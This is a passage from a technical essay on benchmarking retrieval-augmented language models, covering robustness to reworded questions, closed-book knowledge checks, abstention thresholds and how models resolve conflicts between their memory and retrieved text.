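Suppose a model can recall A. O. Smith's 2024 sales figure when asked for "sales" but not when asked for "revenues". The tester removes the figure from the passage and asks about revenues, and the model replies "no such info". RARE marks this as a failure, although the model accurately reported what it could recall. If a model instead recalls the figure only when asked about revenues, RARE places the model in the "does not know" column, requires it to abstain, and marks its correct answer as a failure.

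These cases affect only RARE's overall score, since the test for the query score always includes the correct passage. A tester could repeat the closed-book check with every wording to separate failures of recall from failures caused by the text. Unstable recall should still count against the model somewhere, though, because it also violates invariance.

Thakur and colleagues report even larger swings, also without retrieval. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly in their original wording, 97.0% in at least one wording, and only 23.4% in every wording. The last figure is low partly because each question had many rewordings, about 20 on average across the study and more for MMLU. A model that got each of 21 wordings right 95% of the time, independently,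 would get all of them right only about 34% of the time ($0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$). Thakur and colleagues didn't check their rewordings against human judgement, so the model may have missed some questions because a rewording changed their meaning.

### Same text or a new search?

RARE keeps the text the same when it alters a question, and it searches only with the original wording, so it never measures what happens when a typo sends the search to the wrong passage. Using $v$ for the verdict on a reply, as before, and $R(q')$ for the text that a retriever returns for the altered question, the two possible measurements are

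$$v(q', d_{\text{gt}}) \quad \text{and} \quad v(q', R(q')).$$

The ideal reply can change in an end-to-end test, where the altered question goes through the retriever. If a misspelling of "A. O. Smith" makes the retriever return another company's filing, a model that doesn't know the figure should abstain. Abstaining meets the requirement in the table, but the user still has no answer. Cao and colleagues set a higher standard for the whole system, under which the retriever should find the answer for both versions of the question and the model should reply correctly to both. A target has to specify whether it applies to the language model or to the whole system.

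Perçin and colleagues measured the parts of the system separately. They combined four retrievers with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and wrote five versions of each question for each of five kinds of change. The models answered with no documents, with only the correct documents, and with the top five search results. The table gives the percentage recall in those five results for a dense retriever (BGE) and a sparse one (BM25), on Natural Questions (NQ) and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

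| Question | BGE, NQ | BM25, NQ | BGE, BioASQ | BM25, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.59 | 35.87 | 36.06 | 45.22 |
| More formal | 61.65 | 32.80 | 34.82 | 37.89 |
| Redundant information added | 55.10 | 23.64 | 33.01 | 25.01 |
| Made ambiguous | 51.60 | 23.55 | 30.24 | 33.37 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 50.04 | 25.87 | 30.43 | 35.94 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.35 | 17.12 | 27.83 | 29.87 |

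Adding redundant information to questions reduced BM25's recall on BioASQ by nearly half. This makes sense because BM25 matches words, so every extra word can match the wrong document. On Natural Questions, typos in a quarter of the words reduced the recall of BM25, a sparse retriever, by 52% of its original value and that of BGE, a dense one, by 47%. Perçin and colleagues also conclude that sparse retrievers withstand typos better than dense ones, but on this dataset that is true only when the loss is measured in percentage points.

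When the models had the correct documents, they mostly recovered from typos, especially at the 10% level. A test that keeps the retrieved text fixed would therefore miss most of the harm from typos. It would catch more of the harm from ambiguity, which lowered scores even with the correct documents.

Cao and colleagues likewise found that retrieval made systems more sensitive to wording. They made questions less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure entities, these changes lowered scores by an average of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without. Often the right passage was still retrieved but ranked lower. Typos reduced the recall of one retriever, Contriever, by 22.2% in the top five results but by 12.0% in the top 100. Fetching more passages and reordering them with a second model helped, though systems still did worse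 on the altered questions than on the originals.

Zhang and colleagues compared garbled and correct questions, each paired with documents retrieved using either version. Correcting the question helped even when the documents came from the garbled version, and using documents from the correct version helped even when the question stayed garbled. Doing both worked best. In their main tests, a standard system's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 41.84 with clean questions to 38.04 when 20% were garbled and 34.39 when 40% were. That is an average loss of about 19 points per garbled question, or nearly half the clean score.

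Having a language model correct each question before the search can hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on questions without errors, F1 fell from 41.84 to 27.93. They warn that language models overcorrect, replacing unusual expressions with common ones. A model trained to correct questions with the help of retrieved documents did better, scoring 37.52 with 40% of questions garbled and 42.33 with none.

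Wording can matter still more when the model decides whether to search. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) found that human rewrites of questions reversed this decision in up to 55% of cases. Spelling errors lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require several facts.

One of their examples, however, changes the question. The original asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier, but the human rewrite asks "who was born first", which changes the answer from a film to a person. A model that replied with only the director's name would fail, because the scoring checks for the film's title.

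Evidence on newer systems is mixed. *RAFT* (2026) reports that light typos changed the results of two retrieval-based troubleshooting systems by at most 0.33 percentage points. But the test swapped letters in only 2% of longer words, far fewer than Perçin and colleagues altered. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed the ranking of systems. On the paraphrased questions, GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, ahead of a specialised search system at 66. Claude Opus 4.7 had written the paraphrases, which may have favoured it. The paraphrased set also drew on different questions from the main comparison, so the wording may have had little effect on the ranking.

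## How can a tester find out what the model already knew?

RARE's table can require opposite replies from a model that knows an answer and one that doesn't, so the grades depend on a closed-book check. Zeng and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so asking again should produce the same reply. Collecting one reply takes little compute, but that reply doesn't show whether the answer was far more likely than the alternatives or only slightly more likely.

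### From one reply to ten

A tester can instead let the model choose its words at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, and ask the same question several times. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, a method for training retrieval-augmented models to abstain, draw $N$ closed-book answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and count the question as known if

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i \text{ is correct}] > \delta,$$

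where $\delta$ is a threshold that the tester sets.

Suppose a model gives A. O. Smith's 2024 sales correctly in six replies out of ten. At a threshold of 0.5 it knows the figure, and at 0.9 it doesn't. If the tester now supplies the passage with the sales sentence cut out, RARE's table gives these verdicts:

| Reply | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,818.1 million | pass | fail |
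| "no such info" | fail | pass |
| $3,852.8 million | fail | fail |

If the trimmed passage doesn't change the model's recall, the model will pass about 60% of the time under the lower threshold and never under the higher one. A model with the same memory that always abstains would never pass under the lower threshold and always pass under the higher one.

Ten replies are also a small sample. A model whose long-run rate is 60% will exceed the 0.5 threshold in only

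$$\sum_{j=6}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,10-j} \approx 63\%$$

of repeated checks, so more than a third of the time the tester would put it in the other column. Averages over many questions are much steadier. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight replies per question and a threshold of 0.5. When they resampled their data, the share of facts above the threshold stayed within about half a percentage point. Their main conclusions also held at five other thresholds, although the exact shares moved. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know how much a model knows overall. RARE needs a label for each question, and those labels can still be wrong.

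In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten replies to each question and set the threshold at 1.0, so a single wrong reply meant the model was counted as not knowing the answer. They describe a high threshold as conservative and a low one as aggressive. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer would be for the user, so no measurement can determine it.

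Some researchers leave out the doubtful cases. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven replies are correct and unknown if at least seven are incorrect, and drops the rest. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that this helps in training. They taught Llama-3-8B to abstain on questions it had got wrong, and scored it on TriviaQA with a measure that combines answering and abstaining. It scored 74.4 when the labels came from the accuracy of its answers, and 75.7 when they came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Keeping only the quarter of questions on which the probe was most confident raised the score to 77.1. For Qwen3-8B the three scores were 75.0, 73.3 and 77.6, so discarding the doubtful questions apparently helped more than using the probe's labels.

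A test should keep the questions that a model gets right six times in ten, rather than drop them, and report scores at two or three thresholds. Users will ask such questions, and these are the ones where it is hardest to decide whether to answer.

### Questions about things that happened later

A tester who needs questions the model can't answer from memory can ask about events after its training ended. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) did this in *DECLINECRAFT* with Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items. They gave the retriever the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, then had a language model write 300 questions from pages created after that date. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the wiki didn't document the item until July 2025.

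A model may have seen a page in training even if the page is kept out of the search collection. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro therefore looked up each model's published training cut-off, where there was one, and ran a leakage audit. They asked the models the 300 questions without retrieval and graded the replies against reference answers that another model had written from the later pages. A model that often answers correctly may have seen those pages in training.

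A model can guess the answers to some of the benchmark's questions, so the audit needs a baseline for how often a model would be right without having seen the answers. One such question is whether the new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept, which a model could get right by assuming that the old rule carries over. One way to set the baseline would be to run the audit on a model whose training certainly ended before the cut-off, since its correct answers can only be guesses or inferences. The audit is also closed-book, so a model that saw a page but can't recall it will pass.

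Such questions also go out of date as developers train new models on later material. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro designed their benchmark so that testers can regenerate it with a later cut-off.

A tester can use dates to fill only the "does not know" column. To fill the other column, the tester still has to find questions that the model answers correctly, as Chen and colleagues did when they had ChatGPT write questions for RGB.

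### Guesses and marking errors

A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will get at least six of ten replies right about 38% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts this to about 0.1%, because all ten replies must then be right. But repeated sampling doesn't catch a model that always guesses "yes", because all ten of its replies will be right whenever the answer is yes.

Questions with many plausible answers protect better against lucky guesses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of hidden knowledge, uses questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because these are hard to guess. A sales figure to the nearest $0.1 million is even harder to guess.

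As another safeguard, Calderon and colleagues ask about each fact in two wordings and in both directions. In their example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model counts as knowing this only if it can name the club from the band and the band from the club. This makes passing by luck less likely, but it is too strict for RARE's purposes. A model that can give A. O. Smith's sales when asked should do so, even if it couldn't name the company from the number.

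Marking errors, by contrast, mostly make a model appear to know less than it does. Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues check whether the reference answer appears word for word in the reply, a method that agrees with human markers about 90% of the time. It would reject "$3.82 billion" if the reference answer were "$3,818.1 million", so a model that knew the figure would be recorded as not knowing it. Strict thresholds make this worse. If the marker rejected 5% of correct replies at random, a model that was right all ten times would get a perfect mark only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Matching can also be too lenient, since a reply that lists three candidate answers will pass if one of them is right.

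Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the marker instead. When they had a second model mark a sample of 4,160 replies, the two models' marks matched on 98.2%.

The tester must also decide what to do with closed-book replies that give no answer. Calderon and colleagues leave these out, along with partly correct ones, and compute

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect replies to question $q$. A model that answered correctly once and said "I don't know" seven times would get a perfect 1.0. Such replies were rare in their data, at under 5%. In RARE they could be common, because its prompt offers "no such info" as a reply, and a model that nearly always declines would then fail for declining. Dividing by all the replies would avoid this.

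### Knowledge that the check fails to reach

A wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how well different scoring methods separated right answers from wrong ones. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and $S$ is the score that a method gives an answer, the model's knowledge by that method is

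$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})].$$

One study compared methods that use only the model's output probabilities with a probe trained on its internal activity. The probe found more knowledge in every model, 40% more on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

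In one case, Gemma 2 had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe still ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

The target probably shouldn't treat Gemma as knowing this. RARE's rule concerns what a model can answer, and it would be odd to fail a model for not giving an answer it hardly ever produces. The probe result is better read as a reason not to describe the "does not know" column as ignorance.

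Some of a model's knowledge may appear only under a different setting. Many recent models, for example, can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 knew 61.8% of their facts with reasoning off and 84.1% with it on, even though the facts required no multi-step reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) traced part of the gain to related facts that the model recalls while reasoning, and another part to the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

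Even reasoning models may recall facts better when told to think step by step. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without that instruction, and concluded that by default they don't recall what they know as well as they could.

The closed-book check should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the test. If a tester checked GPT-5 with reasoning off and then tested it with reasoning on, the check would label about 22% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' set as unknown, although the model could recall them during the test. The tester would then count every correct answer from memory on those facts as a failure to abstain. Zeng and colleagues encouraged step-by-step reasoning in their tests, so their closed-book check needs it too.

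Retrieved text can also help a model recall a fact it had already stored, and no closed-book setting will correct for that. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues showed it the source article up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question. GPT-5 produced 95.3% of the facts this way. With reasoning off and only a direct question, it reliably recalled 82.9% of those stored facts, so it recalled about one in six only when given the surrounding text.

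Their prompt closely resembles RARE's lexically similar text. A model might fail the closed-book question about A. O. Smith but recall the missing figure when given the trimmed passage. RARE would then mark the true figure as a failure. This may be rare for company filings, which models probably memorise less well than Wikipedia. A tester could check whether many of the "failures" in this cell are correct answers.

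A model can also reason its way to an answer that it never stored. If it remembers A. O. Smith's 2023 sales and the size of the 2024 decrease, it can subtract to get the 2024 sales. Calderon and colleagues found that models rarely knew a fact only through reasoning, with no sign of having stored it (0.8% of cases for GPT-5 and 3.2% for GPT-5-mini). They regard this route as less reliable, and some of the cases may be educated guesses. Gekhman and colleagues also found that reasoning was more likely to end in a false answer when it contained a false intermediate fact. For RARE, though, a derived answer should count as known if the model reaches it consistently, because a model may never have seen the combined answer to a multi-hop question written down.

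### Does the text make the answer worse?

A tester can also use the closed-book answer as a baseline for measuring harm from retrieved text. If the model answers correctly without the text and wrongly with it, the text probably caused the error.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) based *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* on this comparison. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require several passages) and ASQA (whose questions need information from several sources). They tested 11 models with Wikipedia passages from one sparse and one dense retriever, supplying between 5 and 100 passages ordered best first, best last or shuffled. Let $c(q, k, o)$ be the correctness of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, and $c(q, 0)$ the correctness of the closed-book answer. In each formula below, $Z$ is the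 number of cases.

The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the reply with text is at least as good as the closed-book one:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{q, k, o} \mathbb{1}\left[c(q, k, o) \geq c(q, 0)\right].$$

Retrieval size robustness is the share in which a larger set of passages does at least as well as every smaller set:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{q, o} \sum_{i > 1} \mathbb{1}\left[c(q, k_i, o) \geq c(q, k_j, o) \text{ for all } j < i\right].$$

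Retrieval order robustness falls as correctness varies between orders, where $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation across them:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{q, k} \left(1 - 2\,\sigma_o\left[c(q, k, o)\right]\right).$$

Every model scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this surprisingly high. It is less surprising given that a model that got every question wrong, with or without retrieved text, would score 100% on all three formulas.

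If each answer is simply right or wrong, let $a$ be the model's closed-book accuracy and $h$ the share of its correct closed-book answers that it loses when given text. Then

$$\text{NDR} = 1 - a h.$$

A model that answers 30% of questions correctly without retrieved text, and gets a fifth of those wrong with it, scores 94% for robustness. One that starts at 60% and also loses a fifth scores 88%, although the text harms its correct answers at the same rate. This helps explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored as more robust than the 70-billion one. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the same reason, that larger models have more correct answers to lose.

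With retrieval, Mistral Large did worse than its closed-book performance on about 14% of the questions. If it had answered 60% of the questions correctly without retrieval, it would have lost nearly a quarter of those correct answers. It scored higher than o3-mini without retrieval, but with retrieval it fell below both o3-mini and its own closed-book score. It would have stayed ahead of o3-mini if retrieved text had never made its answers worse.

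Some of these losses may have nothing to do with the content of the passages. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time at random and the text has no effect on it, it would be right without the text and wrong with it in 24% of cases ($0.6 \times 0.4$), for a no-degradation rate of only 76%. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues avoided random sampling, but they ran each setup once and used different instructions with and without passages. Faghih and colleagues showed that wording alone can change many individual answers. A useful control would be to repeat the closed-book question using the retrieval prompt without passages, and count how many answers change.

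Search results mix useful and useless passages, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from irrelevant text. Experiments that control the text suggest that passages close to the topic do the most damage. Park and Lee found this for added distractors, and the earlier work that Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues review includes a similar result for text close in meaning to the question. They also tried having the model pick out the relevant passages before answering, but this did not improve robustness. They suspect that the irrelevant passages a real search returns are hard to recognise.

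Showing the model its own closed-book answer along with the passages improved robustness. It also lowered the maximum accuracy some models could reach, perhaps because they kept wrong first answers that the passages could have corrected.

Sun and colleagues measure harm from irrelevant text more cleanly by using only questions that the model knows and whose retrieved passages lack the answer. Their "denoise rate" is the share of these questions that the model still answers correctly, so a model can't raise it by knowing less.

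### Why one benchmark reports 80% and another 50%

RARE's document scores ran from 0.363 to 0.506, while Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported robustness above 80%. The models differ, but so does almost everything else:

| | Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues | RARE's document score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Search results from Wikipedia | The correct passage, reworded or with its answer removed |
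| Standard | No worse than with no text, with fewer passages or in another order | The reply that the table requires |
| Wrong with and without text | No penalty | Fail |
| Abstaining when neither source has the answer | Forbidden by the prompt | Pass |

The last row matters because Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the models to ignore passages that lacked the answer and reply from memory, adding "You must not refrain from answering the question." The instruction is sensible for measuring lost knowledge, but it rules out declining to answer, which RARE requires in half of its "does not know" cases with altered passages.

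A model could know none of the answers, read perfectly, and make up a number whenever the passage lacks one. Its no-degradation rate would be 100%, because it would have no correct answers to lose when given a passage. On RARE, it would pass the reworded passages and fail the ones with the answer removed, for a document score of 50%, which is close to the best that any model achieved.

RARE's retrieval score is a somewhat closer comparison because it also uses real search results. It still counts a wrong guess as a failure where the no-degradation rate would not.

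Zeng and colleagues need closed-book replies to apply their table, so they could also report how many known answers each model lost when given altered passages. If a model lost few but still had a low document score, its main problem would be guessing or misreading, and training it to trust its memory more would not help.

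## Should the model trust its memory or the text when they disagree?

Suppose the forger of the A. O. Smith passage, which gives 2024 sales as $3,918.1 million instead of $3,818.1 million, also changed the 2023 total so that the sums still work. One model has the true figure in memory and receives the forgery. A second model has the forged figure in memory and receives the genuine passage. Each model then has one figure from memory and another, one digit different, from what looks like a company report. RARE requires the first model to answer from memory and the second to answer from the passage. If the two models are equally confident in their memory, they have no information that distinguishes the two cases, so any way of choosing will fail in one of them.

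A robustness target can pass any correct reply, as RARE does, or pass the reply that was most likely to be correct given the information the model had. Checking for correct replies is much easier, because the tester needs only the right answer and doesn't have to work out which answer was more likely to be correct. But this approach will sometimes fail a model that chose sensibly, and a perfect score is impossible if some test cases look the same to the model but differ in whether its memory or the text is right.

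### Which answer is the better bet?

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's closed-book answer is right, and $r$ the chance that the retrieved text is right. A tester could estimate $p$ from how often the model is right when it is about this confident, and $r$ from how often documents of this kind are right. Assume for now that the two are independent and that two wrong answers never coincide. Memory and text then disagree unless both are right, which leaves three possibilities:

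| What is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| The memory | $p(1-r)$ |
| The text | $r(1-p)$ |
| Neither | $(1-p)(1-r)$ |

The weights add up to $1 - pr$, the chance of a disagreement, and dividing each by that total gives its probability once the disagreement has appeared. The text is likelier to be right than the memory exactly when $r(1-p) > p(1-r)$, which simplifies to

$$r > p.$$

The model should therefore prefer whichever source was more reliable to begin with. Three examples show how much the probabilities can vary:

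| $p$ | $r$ | Memory right | Text right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

In the first row, the weights 0.07, 0.27 and 0.03 add up to 0.37, so the text's share is 0.27/0.37, or 73%. This row might represent a company filing that contradicts the model's vague memory of a sales figure. The second row is more like a forum post that contradicts a well-known fact.

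A disagreement also counts against both sources. The odds that the text is right change from $r/(1-r)$ to

$$(1-p)\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

In the first row, the odds that the text is right start at 9 to 1. They fall to 2.7 to 1 if the text contradicts a memory that is right 70% of the time, and would fall further if the memory were more accurate.

If the first row describes both models in the opening example, both should follow the text, even though the first will then give a wrong figure and the second a right one. Both models pass if the target is based on this choice, but the first fails if the target is based on whether the answer is correct.

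### When the better bet is not good enough

The likelier answer may still be too doubtful to give. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. If the best available answer is right with probability $q$, giving it earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average, which is better than abstaining exactly when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

This is a form of the reject rule, which C. K. Chow derived for character-recognition machines and analysed further in 1970: refuse to classify an input if its most probable class is not probable enough. Kalai and colleagues start from the other end. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and setting the penalty for an error at $t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

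With a penalty of 1, the model should answer in the first two rows of the table and abstain in the third, where neither answer reaches 50%. With a penalty of 3, it should also abstain in the first row, because 73% is just below the required 75%. With a penalty of 9, it should abstain in all three.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm of an error, because that harm differs between applications, and argue that testers should at least state the threshold in the instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that using a single penalty throughout training produces a model suited to only one threshold.

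RARE's pass-or-fail grading favours guessing more than any of these penalties does. When memory and the text disagree, an abstention passes only if both are wrong. A model therefore gains by abstaining only if that is the most likely of the three possibilities, which requires $p$ and $r$ both to be below one half. In the third row, either figure is more likely to be wrong than right, yet a model that picks one passes 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% if it abstains.

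### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Memory and text are often not independent. Both are more likely to be wrong on some questions, such as those about figures a company later restated. Let $b$ be the probability that both are right, however they are related. Then only the memory is right with probability $p - b$, and only the text is right with probability $r - b$. The difference is still $r - p$, so the better bet is the same as before.

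The chance that neither the memory nor the text is right changes with $b$. With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$, independence makes $b$ equal to 0.63. If $b is actually 0.68, the chances after a disagreement become about 6% for the memory, 69% for the text and 25% for neither. The text is still the better choice, but a penalty of 2.5 for errors sets the threshold for answering at 71%, so the model should abstain where it would have answered under independence.

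Wrong answers that coincide have the opposite effect. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if memory and text disagree, one of them must be right. This rules out "neither" and leaves only the comparison between $r$ and $p$.

The harder problem is fitting $p$ and $r$ to the particular case. Suppose a model remembers A. O. Smith's 2024 sales as $3,852.8 million, but the genuine passage gives $3,818.1 million for 2024 and $3,852.8 million for 2023. The model has probably attached the 2023 figure to the wrong year, so it should lower its $p$ sharply. If a passage instead gave sales of $38,181 million, the likely explanation would be a misplaced decimal point, and $r$ should fall. Close reading can thus distinguish many conflicts that a crude estimate of reliability would treat alike, though it can't distinguish a genuine passage from a careful forgery.

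The model also has to be calibrated, meaning that when it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. Suppose its memory is right 70% of the time, but it acts as if the figure were 95%. If the text is right 90% of the time, the model will keep its own answer when the two disagree and be correct in 19% of those cases, when following the text would have made it correct in 73%.

Errors of this size are realistic. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compared the average probability that models gave the tokens of their closed-book answers with how often those answers were right. GPT-4o gave its tokens an average probability of 67.5% but was right 46.7% of the time. For a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 73.2% and 22.8%. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, because the probability of a whole answer is lower than the average probability of its tokens. GPT-4o was underconfident on one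 topic, Olympic records, where its average probability was 49.8% and it was right 62.8% of the time.

Models can also misjudge $r$ because of how a claim is worded. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to about 30 billion parameters false statements in 19 styles, using facts that each model had answered correctly without the statement. Models accepted the falsehood more often than average if it came as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), cited an authority, or used the tone of an adult talking to a child. They accepted it less often if the speaker hedged or said that a brother believed it. Discounting a hedged claim is sensible, but the tone used with children is not evidence that a claim is true. The statements came from a user rather than from retrieved documents, though retrieved documents vary in tone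 too.

### How the models of 2024 chose

Earlier tests of knowledge conflicts often used only false text, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the text. Wu and colleagues built ClashEval to also include cases where the text is right and the model's memory is wrong. They used GPT-4o to write nearly 1,300 questions from web pages on six subjects: drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They then altered the answer in each page by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. A name such as Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

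Each model answered every question with and without a page. The table shows how often each model followed the page in the two kinds of conflict.

| Model | False page, memory right | True page, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

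A model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of conflict would have about the same percentage for both. The gap is 59 percentage points for Claude Opus and 30 for GPT-4o, so both could distinguish them to some extent. Opus resisted false pages about twice as well as GPT-4o without ignoring more of the true ones.

Some of this ability came from detecting implausible values. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. It followed pages that gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Plausibility helped it reject the large errors but not the 45 mg dose, which was 50% too high.

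Models were also less likely to follow the page when they were surer of their own answer, but the effect was weak. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of the closed-book answer, models followed the page 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often. If every page were equally reliable, a model using the decision rule would switch abruptly from the text to its memory once $p$ passed $r$. Differences in how reliable the pages looked would make the switch more gradual, but probably not this gradual.

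Wu and colleagues then tried a correction similar to the decision rule. Of the answers given with and without the page, they kept the one with the higher average token probability. Answers given with a page nearly always have high probabilities, so comparing percentiles worked better, with each answer ranked against others given under the same condition. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

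Whether the correction would help in practice depends on how often documents are false. The accuracy figure appears to give equal weight to the two kinds of conflict. On that reading, the correction saved GPT-4o about 39 errors in every 100 conflicts where its memory was right, and cost it about 13 in every 100 where the page was right. It therefore pays only if the memory is right in at least a quarter of such conflicts:

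$$\frac{13}{39 + 13} = 0.25.$$

GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy was 46.7%. With that value for $p$, memory is right in a quarter of these conflicts when the documents are right a little over 70% of the time. If the same error rates held for a more reliable collection, such as audited company filings, the correction would do more harm than good. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains far more errors than ordinary documents.

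### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term "situated faithfulness" for the ability to answer correctly whether the supplied text is right or wrong. They pair each question with one true text and one false one, and average the model's accuracy on the two:

$$\text{SF} = \frac{\text{Acc}_t + \text{Acc}_f}{2}.$$

Accuracy with true text, $\text{Acc}_t$, can reach 100%. Huang and colleagues cap accuracy with false text, $\text{Acc}_f$, at the model's closed-book accuracy $c$, because a model given false text can only answer correctly from memory. This limits the overall score to $(1+c)/2$, or 85.4% for GPT-4o, which averaged 70.8% closed-book across six datasets.

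Closed-book accuracy is not quite a firm cap on accuracy with false text. GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of a set of ClashEval questions correctly closed-book, but 25.3% when given false text and a warning that the text might be wrong. A false passage can still contain true details that help a model recall the answer, as the source articles did in Calderon and colleagues' experiments. The change of prompt may also have helped.

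If half the texts are true, a model that always follows the text scores 50%, and a model that always ignores it scores its closed-book accuracy, $c$. When Huang and colleagues put the text in the prompt and told the model to use it, GPT-4o scored 53.9% and GPT-4o mini 51.7%. Both would have done better by ignoring every document, since GPT-4o mini's closed-book accuracy was 59.0%. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini was right 81.7% of the time closed-book and 12.3% of the time with false text.

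This comparison also depends on the share of false documents. Half the texts are false by design, so $r$ is 0.5 and the decision rule favours memory whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If 95% of the texts were true, a model that always followed them would score 95%.

Huang and colleagues tested self-guided methods, in which the model chooses between its memory and the text, and rule-based methods, in which a fixed rule chooses. The simpler self-guided method uses a prompt that warns the model that the text may be wrong and puts the question before the text, an order that made models rely more on memory. In the fuller version, the model answers once from memory and once from the text, then writes out its reasons for trusting each answer before picking one. The most successful rule keeps the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and otherwise takes the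 answer from the text. This amounts to the decision rule with the same $r$ for every document.

The table gives situated faithfulness averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | Ignoring the text | Ordinary prompt | Confidence threshold | Best self-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 53.9% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 55.7% |

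The larger models gained more from reasoning about the conflict, while Llama did better with the fixed threshold. A threshold on the model's confidence in its own answer worked much better than one on its confidence in the text (74.3% against 62.1% for GPT-4o), so the models were apparently better at estimating $p$ than $r$.

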